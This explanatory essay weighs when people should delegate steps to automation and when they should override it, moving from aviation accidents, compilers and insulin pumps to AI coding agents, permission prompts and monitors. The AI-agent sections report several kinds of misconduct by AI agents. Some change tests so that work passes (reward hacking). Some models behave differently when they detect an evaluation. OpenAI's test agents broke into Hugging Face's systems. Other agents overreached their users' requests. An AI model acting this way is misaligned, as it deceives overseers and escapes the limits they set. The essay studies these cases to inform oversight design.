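On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

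Inagaki explains that each TCAS unit sends out a signal every second to locate nearby aircraft, and that when both aircraft in a conflict have TCAS, the units exchange data so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. This works only if both crews comply. The Tupolev's crew could not hear the advice TCAS gave the Boeing's crew, and the controller's screen did not show it. Even a good pilot's judgement is a poor substitute for the TCAS advice, because the safe direction depends on what the other crew is about to do.

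Before the accident, official guidance was inconsistent about whether a pilot should follow TCAS or the controller when their orders conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, afterwards made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order to climb or descend even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

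This gives the machine precedence over the controller, but it does not physically prevent the pilot from disobeying. Inagaki's reason for stopping there is that designers cannot foresee every situation. TCAS can also give unnecessary orders. For example, an aircraft may be flying level at 29,000 feet while another climbs towards it with clearance to level off at 28,000. TCAS projects that the climb will continue and may tell the first crew to take avoiding action. Requiring obedience still makes sense, because obeying an unnecessary order usually means a short detour, while ignoring a correct one can be fatal.

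### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. Three units supplied its computers with data such as speed and angle of attack. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit began sending false values in brief spikes. Two minutes later the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pushing the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists 12 people as seriously injured.

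The usual answer to such a failure is redundancy, in which an aircraft carries several sensors and its computers compare the readings. This is a strong argument against designs like the original MCAS on the 737 MAX, which relied on one sensor. If each sensor fails on one flight in 10,000, and the failures are independent, two particular sensors will both fail on only one flight in 100 million.

But Flight 72 already had this redundancy. The ATSB found that the other two data units were working correctly, yet the computers failed to filter out some of the spikes. According to the ATSB findings in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, the algorithm that compared the data was generally very effective but could not handle multiple spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. Extra sensors don't protect against an error in software that handles the data from all of them. A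 comparison would also miss the fault if ice froze two sensors at the same wrong angle, because their matching readings would outvote the correct one.

The defence of redundancy is still partly right. On two other known occasions, a data unit sent similar false values without causing a sudden pitch-down. Flight 72 was the only known case in which the algorithm's weakness caused a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm afterwards. The ATSB was confident that the same type of accident would not happen again, but that assurance covers a known fault, and hard limits also depend on there being few undiscovered faults.

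Some failures do not involve false data. Inagaki describes an A320 that landed in bad weather at Warsaw in September 1993. Its ground spoilers, panels that reduce lift so that the brakes can grip, were meant to rise automatically on landing. The wind kept one main landing gear from settling on the runway, so the computers did not register the landing. The spoilers stayed down for about nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Airbus later changed the rule so that the spoilers rise by 10 degrees when only one main landing gear is on the runway, which reduces lift and helps the other to settle.

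Comparing sensors is also useless when the computer has the wrong goal. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. He decided to land anyway but did not cancel the mode correctly. As he pushed the nose down, the autopilot countered his inputs more and more strongly, and the aircraft crashed.

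An override would have helped at Nagoya, but could hardly have prevented the first pitch-down on Flight 72, which lasted less than two seconds, as FlightGlobal reports, and threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later, which is enough time for a crew to switch off a protection they suspect is using false data. A designer could therefore let the computers act immediately and still provide a guarded switch for faults that persist. Pilots might sometimes use the switch when the data were correct, but they would have to do so deliberately, because pulling harder in alarm would not override the protection.

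## The case for setting goals and limits and leaving the steps to the machine

Arguments about hard and soft limits concern disagreements between a person and a machine, but most delegated choices never lead to one because nobody looks at them. An autopilot makes small corrections throughout an ordinary cruise, and a pilot who examined each one would have no time to think about the weather ahead. Supporters of supervisory control see this as the main reason to leave the steps to the machine.

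One argument for delegating the steps is that people do routine control badly. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) writes that people find it very hard to concentrate on a task for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and that their muscles take about half a second to respond. Computers therefore hold an aircraft's heading, altitude and speed better than pilots do. She thinks such work suits automation when uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. Planning is less suited to it, because a program that finds the fastest route may not know about an accident or a storm.

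Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, write that nobody can follow everything that happens in a complex system, or weigh every relevant factor even with all the information available. They compare the supervisor to a manager who gives general directions and receives summaries while the staff work out the details. Since each machine needs only occasional attention, one supervisor can direct several.

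This position leaves open whether the supervisor or the machine should prevail in a conflict. A supervisor might be able to stop the machine at any moment, as Billings wanted, or might work within hard limits. Supporters claim only that people can stay in control without taking part in every step. They can also accept steps with no override if nobody has a good reason to want one.

### The supervisor's five roles

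Sheridan divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. A supervisor of the driverless mining trucks that Cummings mentions might do all five. Planning would include deciding which loading points the trucks serve and how fast they may go. Teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing, means putting the plan into a form that the computers can carry out. Monitoring means watching normal operation and making small adjustments, perhaps to a speed setting. Intervening means interrupting the automatic process, for example to halt a truck because part of the road has collapsed.

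Learning means using experience to plan better. According to Cummings, driverless mining trucks are so predictable that they would drive over the same tracks repeatedly, creating ruts that make the road difficult for vehicles with drivers. Programmers therefore have to change the trucks' instructions to add some variation to the routes. A supervisor who approved every turn of the wheel might never have noticed the problem, because no single turn was wrong.

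The supervisor's roles also run on different timescales. The supervisor monitors and adjusts in a short cycle, intervenes and gives new instructions in a longer one, and learns and changes the plan in the longest. Approving every step would keep the supervisor busy in the shortest cycle and leave less time for the other two.

Intervening can be simple. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. But the Lion Air pilots had to work out what was wrong before they could choose the right switch. Another version of the list, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, makes diagnosis a separate role. It is probably the hardest role for someone who rarely has to act, especially if their skills have faded.

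Supervisors must also trust the machine about as much as it deserves. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that people act on how trustworthy a system seems. Supervisors who trust it too little spend so much time checking low-level functions that they would rather do the task themselves, and would do it more efficiently. They may also fail to intervene when they should if they trust the system too much.

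### How compilers took over the registers

A programmer writes code that specifies what a program should compute, and a compiler chooses the processor instructions to carry it out. The compiler also chooses which values to keep in registers, the small number of very fast storage locations inside the processor. Fetching other values from memory takes longer.

Programmers could once ask a C compiler to keep a variable in a register. In Ritchie's *C Reference Manual*, an early description of the language by its creator, they did this by writing, for example, `register int i`. Doing so for a constantly used variable, such as a loop counter, made the code smaller and faster. On the PDP-11, the minicomputer that the manual covers, a function could have at most three such variables. Programmers did not have final authority even over these, because Ritchie left compilers free to treat a register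 variable like any other.

Compilers later became better at choosing which variables to keep in registers. Suppose a function contains two loops, each with its own three heavily used variables, and the processor has three registers to spare. If a programmer requests registers for the first loop's variables, only that loop gets faster. A good compiler can use the three registers for the first loop's variables and then reuse them for the second loop's. It can also repeat the analysis when the code or target processor changes, whereas the programmer's request still reflects the old program.

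Some compiler makers came to ignore programmers' requests to keep particular variables in registers. DEC's *Storage-Class Specifiers* explains that advances in register allocation had made the keyword obsolete, so the company's C compiler accepted all such requests but ignored them. Microsoft's compiler does not honour them either, according to the documentation page *Register*. Microchip's *Registers* describes a compiler that tries to honour them only when the programmer has turned optimisation off.

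The C language still has the `register` keyword, but the committee that maintains C++ deprecated it in 2009, warning programmers that it might disappear. According to the committee's issues list, the reason was that the keyword was only a hint, which compilers typically ignored (WG21, 2024). *Remove Deprecated Use of the register Keyword* (Meredith, 2015) then proposed removing it from C++17. In the group responsible for the language's development, 17 members voted for the proposal, three were neutral and three voted against. Asked about restoring the keyword instead, two were in favour and 19 against.

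Meredith also heard from early readers that few people used the ordinary keyword, but considerably more used an extension of it in GCC, a widely used free compiler, that lets a programmer name a particular register. According to GCC's *Specifying Registers for Local Variables*, the only supported use of this extension is to pass values to and from inline assembly, which is processor instructions written by hand inside a C program. A programmer who needs an instruction that expects its input in a certain register can therefore still insist on that register.

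The same page discourages programmers from using the extension to improve the compiler's general choices, because even a minor change to the optimiser could cancel the gain. Elsewhere, the GCC manual advises that letting the compiler choose registers produces the best code in almost all cases. This is the developers' judgement of their own product, not a measured comparison, but DEC and Microsoft acted on the same view.

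Programmers can also override many choices at once through the optimisation settings. In GCC, they can turn optimisation off, which makes a program easier to inspect and lets the old keyword still have some effect. They can forbid inlining, in which the compiler copies a function's code into the places that call it. Another setting makes GCC warn when it fails to inline a function and give the reason. This is supervisory control in Sheridan's sense, because the programmer sets a policy for the whole program and looks only at the exceptions.

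### Automated insulin delivery

A wrong dose of insulin can kill, which is far more serious than a program running slower because of a poor choice of register. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little damages the body over the years, and too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours.

In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program uses the readings to adjust the flow from an insulin pump. The wearer chooses among the glucose targets the system allows, often with a doctor's help, and can suspend delivery at any time. The wearer also tells the program about meals, because injected insulin acts slowly and would take effect too late if the pump responded only after glucose rose. Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop because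 the program controls the background dose but still relies on the wearer to report meals.

A 2025 meta-analysis, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, pooled seven randomised trials of one such system in people with type 1 diabetes. With the automated system, the share of the day they spent with glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre was 11.75 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97), or about 2 hours 50 minutes more each day. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous two or three months, was 0.38 percentage points lower.

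The improvement was similar by day and by night. A pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, including 96 during eight hours of sleep, so the wearer could not approve each one and still rest.

The pooled results do not suggest that the system lowered high glucose only by giving people more insulin than was safe. The share of daytime spent with glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre changed by −0.22 percentage points, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.06. The trials did not show a clear reduction in low glucose, but any increase was probably less than a minute a day.

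Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, found a larger effect in adults with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin but respond to it poorly. Across ten randomised trials with 786 participants, automated delivery increased the time that blood sugar stayed in the normal range by 22.14 percentage points (17.05 to 27.23), or 319 minutes a day.

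Both analyses compare automated delivery with conventional treatment, which can mean several injections a day, so some of the gain could come from having a pump or a better sensor rather than from delegating the doses. People also supervised the machine in these trials, so the results aren't evidence that the wearer's controls are unnecessary.

### Four conditions for delegating steps

People can leave low-level steps to a machine because they can check the result, the machine behaves consistently, its mistakes do limited harm, and someone can undo them. Compilers and insulin pumps meet these four conditions to different degrees.

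Programmers check a compiler's work by running the program on test cases, and someone wearing an insulin pump can look at the glucose readings. Neither has to understand the individual steps. Both machines also behave fairly consistently. Given the same code and settings, the same version of a compiler normally produces the same instructions. An updated version may use the registers differently, but it still has to preserve what the program computes. A pump's program responds to the same readings in the same way, although illness or exercise can change how the wearer's body responds to the dose.

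Harm is harder to limit. A bad register choice only slows the program, but an error in a compiler can make a correct program give wrong results, which is one reason to test the finished program. An insulin pump limits harm by giving small doses. Someone who needs one unit of background insulin an hour receives about 0.08 units every five minutes, so one mistaken adjustment does little harm. A sensor that reads too high for several hours is much more dangerous, because the doses would then all be too large.

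A programmer who dislikes the compiler's choices can change the settings and compile again. A step that people cannot undo may still be safe to delegate if it is small and they can see its effects before many more steps follow. For example, nobody can take a pump's insulin back out of the body, but the doses are small enough that the wearer usually has time to suspend the pump and eat something sugary.

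### How AI agents compare

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero apply similar tests to AI agents. They ask, among other things, how easily someone can verify the result of a task, how far its effects can be undone and how serious a failure would be. They propose a framework for design but do not test it in an experiment.

Some work that people give to agents is easy to check. Tomašev and colleagues mention mathematical proofs and formal verification of code, where a program can do the checking. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so it needs either an agent that people already trust or expensive oversight. Even when a check exists, an agent may find a way to pass it without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent told to make a failing test pass could change the test instead of fixing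 the program. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence about an agent's work than about a compiler's, unless the agent cannot change the test.

Instability is a greater weakness. The language models behind most agents usually choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different commands on different days, and a new version of the model may behave differently again. Tomašev and colleagues add that current models tend to be overconfident when they are wrong, and cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated or adjusted their behaviour to the evaluation. Good results in a trial period therefore may not predict what an agent will do later.

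How much harm an agent can do depends mostly on what it can reach. An agent that edits copies of files on an isolated computer can do little damage, while one with access to a company's email and bank accounts can do a lot. Restricting an agent's access limits the harm only if the agent cannot get around the restriction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as OpenAI confirmed in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

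Steps within one task differ in how reversible they are. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging an entry in a database with deleting the database. They want stricter controls on authority for the irreversible steps.

Agents can meet all four conditions in some software work. If an agent changes a separate copy of the code, cannot alter the tests and has no access to anything else, a programmer can judge the finished change and discard it if it is bad. When an agent negotiates with suppliers by email, the result is harder to check, the agent's behaviour may vary, a bad promise could be expensive and nobody can unsend the message.

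A supporter of delegation might reply that employees would fail these tests too, since they vary from day to day, make expensive mistakes and send emails. Managers delegate to them partly because a good employee stops to ask when an instruction seems odd. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that current agents do this enough, because a model tends to comply with any request that its safety filters do not catch. When work passes through a chain of agents, a small misunderstanding can spread without anyone questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues propose building agents that notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, and then query it or ask a person to confirm it.

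### Grading authority by risk

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose three tiers that give people more authority as risk rises. In low-risk, routine work, such as data entry and basic customer support, the AI system can decide alone. In moderate-risk work, such as content moderation, it may propose decisions, but a person must supervise it. In high-risk work, such as operating surgical robots or deploying autonomous weapons, it should only support a person who makes the final decision. Liu and Xu also require that the person's decision take effect. If a doctor disputes an AI system's diagnosis, the doctor must be able to change it, and the system must then use the corrected version.

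This scheme lets people save their attention for the decisions that most need it. But it assigns authority to whole tasks, which can be too coarse. In insulin delivery, the choice of target deserves more human control than a single five-minute adjustment does, yet the whole task would seem to belong in the highest tier because errors can be fatal. If the wearer had to make the final decision on every dose, the pump could not work through the night, and the wearer would lose much of the benefit that the trials found.

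The risk of a step is often visible only afterwards, which makes it hard to solve that problem by grading each step separately. Data entry seems harmless, but if someone mistypes a patient's weight, a doctor may use the figure to calculate a dose. An agent may delete a file that nobody has opened for months but that the accounts department needs at the end of the year. Steps that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination, as with the orders in a flash crash.

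One answer is to grade steps by type of action instead of by predicted consequences. People usually know in advance that a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider will be hard to undo. A rule requiring an agent to ask before any such step would have protected the accounts department's file, if the person asked to approve the deletion knew what the file was for. The rule would also produce many requests about harmless steps, and approval helps only if people check each request properly.

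An agent won't report a danger it has failed to recognise, so asking it to report risky steps is least dependable where its judgement is worst. Limits on totals, such as a cap on an agent's daily spending or a maximum dose for a pump, don't depend on that judgement.

Designers can also make the steps easier to undo. A system can keep deleted files for a month, hold outgoing payments for a day or let the agent work on a copy until someone has checked the result. A wrong estimate of risk then does less damage, because people can still correct the mistake after they discover it. Some steps cannot be made reversible. If an agent sends someone a confidential document, nobody can make the recipient forget it, so the supervisor has to decide beforehand whether the agent should be able to open the document.

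## Whether approving each step catches mistakes

AI coding agents offer the best test of whether people check approval requests properly, because a developer may answer dozens or hundreds a day and the software records the answers. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and Anthropic collected much of it.

### What a permission prompt shows

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code originally needed the developer's approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The agent stopped, and a permission prompt showed the proposed action for the developer to accept or refuse.

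Products differ in how much their approval prompts show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that only ask whether to allow an action, so the user has to guess what the action involves. Claude Code shows the command itself, which technical users can judge but most other people cannot. A few products also explain why the action might be risky.

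Even someone who reads the whole command may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in a similar way.

According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an approver has to judge how a command will affect security in a particular workspace and whether the user's request covers those effects. Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. That command is harmless in one project but destructive in another whose build instructions call a dangerous tool. The paper tested automated approvers on pairs like this, and those that relied on the command's text blocked both versions. A developer who sees only the text can't tell the two cases apart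 either without opening the build instructions, which takes much longer than clicking "yes".

### Why approvals fall and interruptions rise

More experienced Claude Code users check fewer actions in advance. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

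Both figures can rise because interrupting the agent partly substitutes for approving each step. A developer who approves each edit can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. With automatic approval, the agent may already be on its next step when the developer notices the bad edit, so the developer has to stop it. Experienced users are moving from approving each step to intervening only when they see a problem, so some of their refusals become interruptions.

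Anthropic reads the rise as a sign of active monitoring, and suggests that experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in. That is plausible, but the figures are averages over all accounts with similar experience, so they do not show that the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have different habits and harder tasks than those who give up after ten. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* judged that experienced users did not intervene much more often, and even they let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

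Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical context or correct it, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons that Anthropic listed, so the rise in interruptions shows that people steer their agents but gives little evidence of whether they catch dangerous commands.

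### The planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that directly measured whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

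Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

These counts also show that the testers would have added little to the check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 instead of 937. Those six are 5% of the missed commands, a smaller share than the testers caught of the rest, which suggests that people are not especially good at noticing what the machine overlooks.

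Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop paying attention to them. But Anthropic does not explain how the experimenters chose when to plant the command. If hasty testers reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, part of the drop is due to the different mix of testers at that point. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failure, because testers let through about 83% of the commands even early on.

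Developers in general may well do better, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default. But even if developers working on their own projects stopped such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would stop only about 41% of them.

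More seriously, Anthropic does not report how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands in this experiment. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If ten of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, a check that blocked 89% of those and 1% of the safe ones would stop about nine dangerous commands and 100 harmless ones. That may be tolerable, because Claude usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user, but without the real figure nobody can tell how much useful work the check prevents. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure does not separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

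Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users had chosen their own mode and the rates among flagged sessions are not the rates among all sessions.

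Without an automated check, many developers would not have approved each step carefully anyway. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found the same behaviour in 80 of the 290 reports it collected of trouble with agents. In those 80, users had approved actions automatically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

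### Independent tests

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, such as reading sensitive files and running destructive commands, and 64% of the developers often approved at least one type without close review. This was nearly as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote (61%) as among the others (67%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

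Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much they used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the survey cannot show how many harmful actions they let through. Still, they had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness, and Wu and colleagues recruited them through LinkedIn and a recruitment platform, not through a company that sells agents.

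An independent experiment gives much better evidence on human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules for whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories, such as spending money.

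People who approved every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach than those who wrote rules (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Model review blocked 14.5 points more than the rules did (3.2 to 25.8). Yan's counts imply that people approving each action blocked roughly 60%, model review 54% and rules 40%. The gap between approval by people and model review is smaller than the margins of error in the other two comparisons, so they appear to have done about equally well.

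Any of several differences could explain why people did so much better here than in Anthropic's experiment. They had only 18 actions to judge and no programming to do in between. More than a third of the actions overstepped the request, so suspicion was often right. The prompts described everyday actions, which are easier to judge than shell commands. Recognizing that an action oversteps a request is also a different task from recognizing a dangerous command.

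Having fewer prompts did not by itself make people more careful. The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, mostly because five of the actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. The rules decided little in advance, since participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They approved much of what the agent asked for, including 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the danger.

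Yan cites AmPermBench, a test in which automated permission systems also missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so the check would probably do worse than 89% on unclear cases.

### Approving plans and approving actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

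The two percentages measure different things. Most individual commands are safe and routine, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A plan can be safe but still not what the user wants. Rejecting a plan is also routine, because in Claude Code the user does it by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change. The 39% therefore includes many requests for a different approach and is not a rate of detected mistakes.

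People seem to have more to contribute to planning than to execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about execution, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A developer who knows whether the customer database should move to a new server this week may have no opinion about the 40 commands that move it.

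An agent can still run unsafe commands after a person approves its plan. A plan to "remove unused files" can be sensible even if the agent then deletes the wrong folder. Plan approval is a good way for people to control the goal and general method, but something else has to catch errors in the steps.

### Approval is no longer the default

In Claude Code, the automated check now usually does that job. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and opened it to all users in July. Since 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has set another default. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, this also applies to interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code on every plan from version 2.1.283. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms the change for interactive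 sessions in a check dated 12 November 2026.

Users can still approve each step in Manual mode, which is the default for scripted runs and for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In auto mode, users can write rules that force a prompt for particular commands. Claude Code also returns to manual prompts after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

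### Whether better design would help

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) offer a different explanation for such failures, though they do not discuss the experiment with planted commands. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that current agents make good oversight nearly impossible because the user has to get a job done, follow a fast stream of technical detail and foresee what each step might damage, all at once. On this view, people approve carelessly because of how developers have designed the task, so their carelessness does not show that human oversight cannot work.

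They first suggest changing the approval prompt. A person could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption the approval rests on. These extra steps should be rare, so the agent would do minor work within agreed limits without asking. It would then present each complete piece of work for review at once, with all the changes marked. Software would check whatever does not require judgement.

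Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that organisations test their overseers, by watching for people whose reviews get quicker while their approval rate stays the same and by planting known errors, or "canaries". Anthropic used a planted command to measure attention, whereas Mitchell and colleagues would treat a missed canary as a sign that the person needs a break, a different task or retraining. They also recommend shifts for long jobs, regular practice without AI, and an end to output targets that reward quick approval. Where possible, the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval.

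Some evidence supports the remedies that give people better information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without close review. This is only a correlation, since careful people may simply do both. Yan's experiment is also encouraging, because people did about as well as the model when they had a few requests to judge and could understand them.

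The early results from the planted commands suggest that breaks and shifts would not be enough. If rested testers perform like testers early in a session, rest would bring them back to about 17%, which is still very poor. Most of the improvement would have to come from clearer information, fewer and better-chosen decisions, and stronger incentives.

The proposals also have drawbacks, some of which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance, and measuring how people review is a form of workplace surveillance. A freelance developer cannot hand the approvals to a colleague. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems weakens the skills overseers need. If so, a better prompt would address only part of the problem.

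Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks to supplement human review, and Anthropic still wants people to review the most consequential changes. They disagree mainly about whether a person can be a dependable safeguard for ordinary steps if the design is good enough.

### An experiment that would decide

Nobody has yet compared a well-designed approval system with an automated check on the same dangerous commands. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning developers to four groups for several weeks while they work on their own projects. The first group would get ordinary approval prompts. The second would get a redesigned system that shows a command's likely effects, groups related steps and tells people when they have missed a dangerous command planted as a test. The third would rely on the automated check alone, and the fourth would have both the check and the redesigned system.

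The researchers would plant dangerous commands at random moments. They would change only the text of the prompt, so nothing harmful could run. They would also plant harmless commands that look similar, because otherwise a group could appear vigilant just by refusing more of everything.

If poor design is the main cause, people with the redesigned system should stop far more dangerous commands than people with ordinary prompts, refuse few harmless ones, and still do both in the final week. If they catch few dangerous commands, or catch more at first and then fewer as the novelty wears off, step-by-step approval is probably a bad job to give people, however good the design. The fourth group would show whether people catch enough of what the check misses to justify the interruptions.

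The planted commands would have to be rare, because developers who saw one every hour would start looking for them. The researchers would then be measuring developers who were more watchful than they are in ordinary work.

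## Whether human overrides improve results

Overrides improve results only if people gain more by correcting the machine's mistakes than they lose by replacing its good choices with worse ones. Counting only the corrections leaves out those losses.

### A break-even test

Suppose a machine makes the wrong choice at a rate e. A person who reviews its work rightly overrides a share h of those errors and gains B each time. The same person wrongly overrides a share f of the machine's correct choices and loses C each time. Reviewing a choice costs k. The average gain per choice is then e·h·B, and the average loss from spoiled choices is (1 − e)·f·C. Letting the person override is better than letting every choice stand if

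e·h·B > (1 − e)·f·C + k

Human overrides can make results worse even when the person corrects most of the machine's errors and leaves most of its correct choices alone. In an invented example, a machine makes 1,000 choices and gets 5% of them wrong. A person reviewing them corrects 60% of the errors but spoils 4% of the correct choices. The person therefore corrects 30 of the 50 errors and spoils 38 of the 950 correct choices, leaving 58 wrong choices. If an error and a spoiled choice do equal harm, the overrides make the results slightly worse, even without counting the time and money spent on review.

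The table shows how the result changes if an error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled choice, or if the machine is wrong only 1% of the time. Each spoiled choice counts as one unit of harm.

| Machine's error rate | Harm from one error | Gain from corrections | Loss from spoiled choices | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 30 | 38 | −8 |
| 5% | 10 | 300 | 38 | +262 |
| 1% | 1 | 6 | 39.6 | −33.6 |
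| 1% | 10 | 60 | 39.6 | +20.4 |

The person is equally skilled in all four rows. A better machine leaves fewer errors to correct and more good choices to spoil, so useful overrides can become harmful unless people override more selectively. If errors and spoiled choices do equal harm, this person's overrides do as much good as harm when the machine is wrong 6.25% of the time. The effort of reviewing also matters more as the machine improves. In the last row, it cancels the whole gain if it exceeds about 0.02 units per choice.

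Someone who overrides at random is as likely to override a correct choice as an error. If overriding a correct choice does as much harm as leaving an error in place, random overrides improve results only when the machine is wrong more than half the time. A person helps by overriding much more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right.

### Overrides in retail

A company can test whether overrides improve results by ignoring some of them at random, which shows what would have happened without them. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, report such an experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchant's decision in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability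 by 5.77%.

Merchants' overrides increased profits on products in their growth stage but reduced them on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that new products have little sales history, so the tool makes more errors and merchants are more likely to know something the data do not yet show.

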